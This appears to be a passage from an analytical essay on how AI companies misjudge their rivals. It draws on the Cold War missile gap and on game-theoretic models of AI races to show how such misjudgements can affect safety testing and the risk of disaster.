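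Some of the cases in the table fit this pattern. Microsoft's executives dismissed OpenAI in 2018, before they had tried to copy BERT. After their engineers spent six months struggling to copy it, Scott decided Google was years ahead. Google underestimated OpenAI when it already had a working chatbot of its own. OpenAI's leaders overestimated Google at a time when they were short of money and the project looked extremely hard.

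The theory may fit too easily, because it could predict that an AI founder will either overestimate or underestimate rivals. People who already know the outcome can easily decide that a task must have felt hard. Founders also choose their field, and Cain and colleagues found that people who choose to compete at something difficult tend to think they are good at it. In addition, the differences in the experiment were small.

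### Worst cases and false alarms

Some overestimates may be deliberate caution. After OpenAI declared a "code red" over Gemini 3, Altman said in an interview that it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly when a potential competitive threat emerges". Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, reports that OpenAI had declared another code red over DeepSeek earlier that year, and that Altman expected one or two a year for a long time. He compared declaring them to responding to a pandemic, where acting early does far more good than acting later.

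The reasoning is sound if false alarms are cheap. A company should act when:

probability that the threat is real > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

If declaring a code red does a tenth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. A company following this rule could be wrong almost nine times in ten and still be acting sensibly. A false alarm can also be useful. According to Windows Central, Altman said that Gemini 3 and DeepSeek had both exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's product strategy.

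A code red is therefore poor evidence of what executives believe about a rival. People who forget that it began as a precaution can misjudge the rival. An employee who hears that the company is on high alert, for example, may reasonably conclude that the competitor is ahead, and may repeat that as fact.

Few of the errors seem to have come from a rival's own publicity. The only clear case is Sernau, who relied on a score that Vicuna's creators had published for their own model.

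### When a strong rival is useful

At least four of the five overestimates came from people who stood to gain if others believed them. Altman wanted government money in 2017, and he was negotiating with Microsoft within months of his 2020 email. Musk wanted to expand Tesla's AI work, and Scott wanted Microsoft to invest. Some of the people who made underestimates also had a reason to play down their rivals' progress. Microsoft's executives were turning down a request for subsidised computing, and Google's were explaining to their staff why they hadn't launched a chatbot.

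Wanting money doesn't prove that someone was insincere, because a person who really fears a competitor will also ask for it. Not everyone who wants money exaggerates the threat, either. On the day Musk predicted certain failure, Brockman proposed expanding OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and he argued for it by saying how well OpenAI compared with its rivals.

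The argument that America is in an AI race with China has brought some companies money and helped others resist regulation. Transformer traces the argument to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a government commission led by Schmidt urged the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than America on AI, and his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence deal.

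In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

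Transformer concludes that Silicon Valley has overstated the race. Its best evidence concerns China's intentions. The Chinese government's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and the state hasn't gathered the country's computing power for one large project. The article discloses that its author was writing a paper making the same case, and that Transformer's main funder has also funded research groups that influenced American policy on China.

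People who think the threat is real can accept much of this. Amodei has warned that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. That could happen even if private companies did the work without a government plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed the race was "very competitive". The supporters also disagree about policy in ways that a shared commercial motive can't explain. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

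The table gives both sides some support. Altman overestimated China's intentions when he described a Chinese Manhattan Project, but all three errors about Chinese capability were underestimates. Schmidt placed Chinese labs too far behind in 2024, even though he had led the commission that warned about China in 2021.

### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe, which could explain errors even when no one has a motive for them. He had made the same argument in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), adding that existing beliefs have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in those beliefs. One of his examples was an experiment using playing cards with switched colours, such as a red spade.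 People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

This predicts outdated estimates more than consistently high or low ones. Someone who thinks a rival is weak will underestimate it as it improves, and someone who thinks it is dominant will keep overestimating it after others catch up. Musk's emails fit the second pattern. He had feared DeepMind since at least 2016, and in December 2018 he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, the rocket company he considered hopelessly behind his own SpaceX. Altman had told him nine days earlier that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, but Musk didn't mention that progress in his forecast.

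Jervis didn't think this was always irrational. Scientists couldn't make progress if they dropped a good theory after every odd result, and people judging a rival also have to allow for deception. He thought people usually err by changing their minds too slowly, but he warned against assuming that those who turned out to be right had reasoned better. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill happened to start with the right one. The same caution applies to the table's verdicts, since Altman was right in 2022 that an open model was coming but expected it from the wrong company.

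## What was the missile gap, and does the comparison with AI hold?

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. They were wrong, and from about 1959 the United States was probably ahead. People who worry that AI developers will talk themselves into a dangerous race often cite this "missile gap". It is unusually well documented because the US government has declassified its intelligence agencies' estimates, including their disagreements, and CIA analysts later worked out how many launchers the Soviet Union really had.

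### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA study of the episode. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence guessed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. It also estimated future production from the floor space of the Bison factory, assuming that it ran two shifts, would get faster with practice and would soon have help from a second plant. In 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

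Economists at the CIA found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. But the economists saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was probably building in batches of five, and so making about half as many planes as the Air Force thought. The Air Force objected, with some reason, that the sample was too small. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

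The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, before the two sides had settled the argument, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies dropped their bomber forecast but kept the belief behind it, that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. According to Kaplan, the Air Force essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and left the number at 500.

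### The forecasts and the true numbers

The agencies published their agreed views in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), with dissents in the footnotes. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958 they forecast 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

In February 1960 the agencies approved the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59, 1960). They now focused on launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one. They expected 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. By August they disagreed so much that the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* contained three rival projections and 36 dissenting footnotes.

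The majority lowered its figures in June 1961, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). It lowered them much further in September, in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true numbers in the table's last row come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter that drew on later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

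| Date of estimate | Whose view | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | Between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | About 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | About 550 |
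| June 1961 | Army and Navy | A few | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| True number | | 4 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, although it was made only 16 months in advance. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was correct, even though it was made further in advance. By then the agencies had photographs of the launch sites under construction and knew roughly how long a site took to build.

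The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates from August 1960 onwards. Kaplan says that as early as February 1960 they forecast only 50 missiles for mid-1961, but the declassified conclusions show that in February they expected about 140 on launchers. The lower figure matches what they estimated in August, so he seems to have combined the two estimates.

### Why the forecasts were so high

The analysts couldn't count Soviet launchers, so they estimated how many the Soviet Union could build and how many it would need. In February 1960 they based the low end of their range on the output of one missile factory and the high end on two. They calculated that with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviet Union could be very confident of severely damaging the air bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers. They saw no sign of the crash programme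 needed to build that many, so they predicted a smaller force.

The intelligence analysts knew that Soviet capacity was a poor guide to Soviet intentions. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson wanted to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick", and the Senate committees' lawyer questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for hours. But the analysts had almost no direct evidence of Soviet intentions either, and inferred them partly from what they themselves would have wanted in the Soviet planners' place.

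The analysts' best evidence was the missile tests, which they misread. Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, they assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. The SS-6 was a good rocket but an awkward weapon, because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed a railway line and used fuel that the crew could not leave in the missile for long. In 1961, the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and press on with a smaller missile.

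The small number of Soviet tests should also have been a warning. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing or hiding many more. In his company's experience, an ICBM needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six could not be right if the Soviet Union was about to have 100 missiles. An intelligence committee looked for the extra tests and found none. Lanphier was right that the test count and the forecast were incompatible, but he doubted the count when it was the forecast that was wrong. The CIA took several more months to accept this.

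Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter report that a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact that June. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the claim was a bluff and the ICBM force hardly existed.

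### Looking for something that wasn't there

Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, compared the forecasts with what the United States had needed to deploy its own missiles. He estimated that a Soviet force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen construction on that scale, but American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the sites could have been in the areas they had missed.

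In early 1960 a working group reviewed every suspected launch site, including a long list that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. By April it had assessed about 95 places. It confirmed only Tyuratam, already known as the test range. It rated four others as possible and 12 as undetermined, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

The Air Force took this result to mean that the search was missing the missiles, and raised its forecast. The Army objected in an August 1960 footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right, but the search had covered only part of the Soviet Union and couldn't rule out missiles elsewhere.

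On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected sites, including two real ones, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. That ended the flights over Soviet territory. In August the United States recovered film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite for the first time. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. The pictures were less sharp, but analysts could now check large areas and rule out suspected sites.

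By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. They found that many suspected places had no missiles, and identified three sites under construction for the new, smaller missile. Penkovsky's reports supported these findings. The Air Force still disagreed. According to the fuller text of the CIA's September estimate, one of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy suggested a substantial ICBM force, but a government that was bluffing could have acted the same way.

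### When did anyone find four missiles?

Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that a 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, when the United States had about 40. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, follows Ellsberg and attributes the figure to the June 1961 estimate.

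The declassified text contradicts this. In June the majority estimated 50 to 100 launchers, and only the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. The September range of 10 to 25 is much closer to Ellsberg's figure of four, but still above it. At that point the CIA had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk, and thought there might be as few as two, or four or more. Parkinson and Potter date the first firm identification of Plesetsk as an SS-6 site to a satellite mission in 1962.

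Ellsberg therefore has the right number, four, but the wrong date. He wrote more than 50 years later and probably combined what he read in 1961 with what he learned afterwards. His main point still holds, because the United States would have been ahead even if the Soviets had had 25 launchers. But no single document revealed the truth, and the majority revised its estimate substantially twice in 1961 before getting close.

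### Who believed which number?

The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Each service's estimate suited its budget interests, so a reader could not have told from motives alone who was right. The CIA and Air Force had another reason to dismiss the Navy, whose intelligence chief, according to Kaplan, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

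SAC's intelligence officers went further than the rest of the Air Force, claiming that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Nobody could disprove this by searching and finding none, since well-hidden missiles wouldn't be found.

Many people who worried about the gap saw only some of the estimates. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, including RAND, whose analysts then had to rely on the Air Force's figures. As a precaution, they tested whether their conclusions still held if the Soviet Union attacked with 250 missiles, or even 150, instead of 500. Their calculations were sound, but the range they tested was too narrow because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

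In 1958 President Eisenhower had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the U-2 flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

### What the United States built

Sputnik and the missile scare led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time, and it did not reverse course when the error came to light. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 54 larger Titan II missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, refused Air Force requests for many more Minutemen, but the American force was still far larger than the Soviet force of 1961.

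In a speech in September 1967, McNamara said that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a large build-up, but knew it had the capacity for one, so it built more missiles as insurance. He admitted that with better information the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The government had kept planning for what the Soviet Union could build even after learning what it had built. Some of the spending made sense anyway, because missiles in submarines and silos were harder to destroy than bombers on a runway, which made a surprise attack less tempting.

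Correcting the error also carried a risk. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

### The argument against sprinting

Belfield uses this history to warn AI experts. His argument has five steps:

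1. Brilliant and well-meaning experts became convinced that a dangerous regime was rushing to build a decisive weapon.
2. The regime had decided not to.
3. The experts persuaded their own government to rush, and then did much of the work.
4. The rush was unnecessary, and it brought a dangerous weapon into the world sooner.
5. AI experts could make the same mistake about a rival, most likely China, and leave too little time to make advanced AI safe.

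He concludes that experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He also warns them that secrecy can protect a false belief, as it did at RAND. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* made a similar argument to policy makers in 2022.

Both accounts also use the American atomic bomb as an example. Scientists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi supported the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942 Germany decided against a large programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The United States went ahead, and in 1944 spent 0.4% of its national income on the project. Soviet spies stole some of the results, so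 the project also helped America's next rival build a bomb.

The German case fits the argument better than the missile gap does. Scientists persuaded the US government to take the bomb seriously, but Eisenhower had already given the ICBM programme the highest priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The missile scare is therefore more likely to have increased the number of missiles than to have determined when the first ones arrived, although Belfield thinks it may have brought American ICBMs forward by about five years.

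The claim that the Soviet Union wasn't racing is also only partly true. In September 1961 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. American estimates of that force had been about right. The Soviet Union had skipped its first ICBM, which worked badly, but it was urgently developing its second.

### Hindsight and the opposite mistake

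A decision can be right even if the fear behind it turns out to be false. In 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientists knew little about the German programme, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. Even a small chance of that could justify a very expensive project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts this and says the scientists were surely right to go ahead that year.

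The scientists' response after the evidence changed is harder to defend. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist who resigned for that reason. The others stayed for various reasons, including the war with Japan, but people who have spent years on a project are also reluctant to conclude that it is no longer needed.

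The missile gap also differs from the AI case because the government could improve its information fairly quickly. Eisenhower approved the Corona programme in February 1958, and its photographs settled the question three and a half years later. Waiting for them carried some risk, but the United States already had a large bomber force, so it wasn't defenceless without an immediate rush to build missiles.

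American governments have also underestimated Soviet weapons programs. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one on 29 August 1949. In the mid-1960s, American estimates of future Soviet ICBM numbers were often too low, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. An analyst who lowered every Soviet forecast because of the missile gap would have done badly in that decade.

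Belfield acknowledges that some estimates have been too low and others correct. His cases show that intelligent people can badly overestimate a rival, and that doing so can be harmful. But he chose them because they were overestimates, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies have much better evidence about one another than the CIA had about the Soviet Union. When the first missile forecasts came out, no American had seen a Soviet ICBM. AI companies can test one another's released models, which is a large part of why their recent estimates of those models have been fairly accurate.

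There is also little doubt that the companies are competing. They sell similar products to the same customers and hire one another's staff. Belfield imagined a future sprint costing about $84 billion a year. Anthropic's computing contracts alone are worth at least six times that annual figure, though they are spread over many years. A company could still be wrong about whether its rival is three months ahead or three months behind, but it is unlikely to discover that the rival was never competing.

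The missile gap comparison works better for the Chinese government's plans. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was the same kind of mistake. American officials could repeat it by concluding that China must have a huge state programme because it has the engineers and factories for one. But Chinese companies would be strong competitors even without such a programme, so proving that none exists wouldn't show that America had a comfortable lead.

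Errors about AI also tend to come to light sooner, because developers release models often. Belief in the missile gap lasted nearly four years, whereas DeepSeek disproved the US commerce secretary's 2023 estimate of China's lag after only 13 months. Some errors can still do harm before they are corrected, since a lab can cut short its safety tests within a week, long before its rival's next model shows whether it needed to hurry.

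Ideas spread between AI developers much faster than missiles could between superpowers. DeepSeek's R1, which some commentators called a "Sputnik moment", came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. This quick spread makes a long lead less likely, so a lab should be more sceptical of claims that a competitor is years ahead. It also means a lab that speeds up may speed up its rivals, as the Manhattan Project did.

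AI progress is harder to measure than a missile force. Once American analysts had good photographs, they could agree on what a launcher was and look for more. AI has no equivalent unit, and the main indexes sometimes give conflicting results, so even complete access to a rival's models might not show who is ahead.

### Where it holds

A rival's internal models, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, are as hard to see as Soviet launch sites were. Outsiders are likely to extrapolate from what they can see, as the CIA did when it watched the SS-6 tests and expected hundreds of launchers.

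Outsiders can overestimate or underestimate a rival when they see its activity or silence but not the decision behind it. The Soviet Union skipped a generation of missiles, so its force was much smaller than its tests suggested. Meta was silent in the year after Llama 4 while it built a much better model, which led outsiders to underestimate its progress.

Satellite pictures of data centres don't solve this problem, because they show how much a company could do, not what it has done. In that respect they are more like the Air Force's measurements of the Bison factory than the Corona pictures of launch sites. An analyst who multiplies a building's power supply by an assumed number of training days is making the same kind of estimate that the Air Force made from floor space and labour shifts. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the company may never have trained a model with that much computing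 power.

The Soviet bluff also has a partial equivalent in AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that faked advances could lead other countries to chase abilities nobody has. This danger is greater with secret military systems than with chatbots that anyone can test.

A lab's staff may also be in the position of RAND's analysts. If they hear about rivals mainly from executives who want them to work faster, they may test their plans against much too narrow a range of estimates. To avoid this, they would need to know what the company's most sceptical analysts think and how those analysts reached their view.

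The missile gap can mislead people who apply it too simply. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used it to criticise excited warnings about an "AI gap" with China, noting that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, the most influential research and the best researchers. It also warned against complacency, and was right that there was no reason to panic. But the clearest American errors about Chinese capability since then have been underestimates. People who concluded from the missile gap that frightening claims about rivals are usually false would have been more surprised by DeepSeek and Kimi K3 than people who had never heard of it.

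A rival's intentions are the hardest thing to check, even when the rival is telling the truth. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, and it did. Soviet officials apparently suspected that the programme continued in secret, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in violation of a treaty it had signed. If an AI company stopped training its strongest model for safety reasons, its competitors might not believe it either, because they would see its data centres using as much power as before.

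## Does misjudging a rival make a developer take more risk?

A developer that overestimates a rival may cut its safety testing to keep up, or it may decide it has lost and stop trying. One that underestimates a rival may take its time over safety and lose to a company that spent less time on it. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races, but most of these compare players who know more about their rivals with players who know less, and leave out players who are confidently wrong. The models still show what a developer's safety choices depend on, so we can work out the effects of some mistakes.

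### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work responds to a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called the capability range. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

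A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which can decide the race if the range of capabilities is narrow, but ability usually decides it if the range is wide.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They solve the model for three states of information.

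In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by the capability range. Winning is worth more to it than losing by its safety level times its enmity. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when:

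safety level = capability range ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Two teams with enmity 1 and a range of 1.5 choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. With a range of 2, they take every precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes more risk. With two teams at enmity 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 2, the winner's capability averages two-thirds of the maximum, or 1.33. The winner's safety level therefore averages 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

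If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks only at its lead over the second team:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader. The table gives the chance of disaster for several combinations, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

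| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race between two bitter rivals is more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. The difference is largest when the range of possible capabilities is wide. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, however strong they are.

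Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, though, as when enmity is 0.5 and the range is 1. The number of competitors can also matter more than what they know. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when nobody knows anything, and with five teams, what they know makes little difference.

### What if the leader is wrong?

Nobody in this model has a false belief. A team that can't see its rival's capability still knows the range of possible values and that each is equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible extension but leave it out.

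This example is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's formula for public information. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If it overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would also have won with a safety level of 0.6.

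Underestimating the rival can also be dangerous. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. At enmity 1, the second team's equilibrium strategy is to drop all its precautions. The leader finishes 0.4 behind, so the second team wins and disaster is certain. Without the mistake, the chance of disaster would have been 80%. If the second team had foreseen the leader's mistake, it could have kept a safety level of almost 0.4 and still won, and the chance of disaster would have been just over 60%. An underestimate can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what the rival expects.

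These results depend on the winner taking everything and the higher score always winning. Real AI companies can lose the lead and regain it a few weeks later, as OpenAI did after Gemini 3.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. They add a number called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in performance (capability minus safety) improves the chance of winning:

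chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead))

At decisiveness 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning at decisiveness 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a competitor win. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a little extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had much better estimates, and the United States was greatly increasing its spending.

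Decisiveness also changes the effect of public knowledge. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less. In a very decisive race, the added risk from close rivals can outweigh the reduced risk from distant ones. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so public knowledge is safer than private. In one example, with a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches 6. That is already quite decisive, since a state with a performance lead of 0.5 would win about 95% of the time.

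The example favours openness. With the same range and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both private and public knowledge when the race is completely decisive. With a wider range, public knowledge would be clearly worse at that extreme, and the switch would probably come at a lower level of decisiveness. But the general point holds, and it weakens the 2013 paper's case for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that the race is safest when nobody knows even their own capability, but AI companies can't return to that state because they constantly test their own models.

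It's unclear how decisive the race between AI companies is. The best model has changed hands many times, and a company that falls a month behind doesn't go out of business, which suggests the race isn't very decisive now. But if AI systems began to do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead might grow quickly, which would make the race much more decisive. Openness about capabilities could therefore be helpful now but dangerous later.

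In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that public knowledge stops competitors from wrongly believing they are behind and racing as a result. This is the most direct argument that misjudgement causes danger, but their model doesn't include it, because nobody in it has a false belief either. They also point out that leading AI labs published their results and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model wouldn't predict. Labs have since become more secretive, so that evidence is dated. They warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

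Their historical cases have the same limitation. They classify the missile gap as a race with private information and a large gap, in which the United States believed it was behind and so took more risk. This fits the history only roughly, because the American belief was false, whereas a weak player in the model knows it is weak. For a large, public gap, they use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they couldn't win a race, so they accept help with civilian technology instead. The space race is their case of a small, public gap, because Sputnik showed the United States that it was close behind and led it to hurry. Their case of a small, private gap is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. The cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they don't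 test it.

Learning that a rival is far behind may not be reassuring if the two are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

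Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Each chooses half the safety level it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, provided that neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both sides' precautions count equally. The exception is a side that would otherwise have had more than enough reason to take every precaution. This version may suit AI better, because a company that is behind can still be running a dangerous model.

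### If one company stops, will the other notice?

The models so far have each team choose its safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask what such a pause would take. In their model, two companies each improve their technology until they choose to stop, and they can't start again. A better product raises a company's profits and lowers its rival's. While either continues, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

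If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If the news is delayed, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and it still faces the risk of disaster. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, because neither can gain by stopping alone.

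Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for how slow is too slow when the risk is constant:

slowest workable detection rate = (discount rate × own gain) ÷ (risk − own gain + rival's harm)

The discount rate measures impatience. "Own gain" is the rate at which a company's profits grow as it improves its technology, and "rival's harm" is the rate at which they shrink as its rival improves. In the paper's example these are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the risk is 1, so the rate is 1/15. Racing forever can therefore be an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes at least 15 units of time to arrive, on average.

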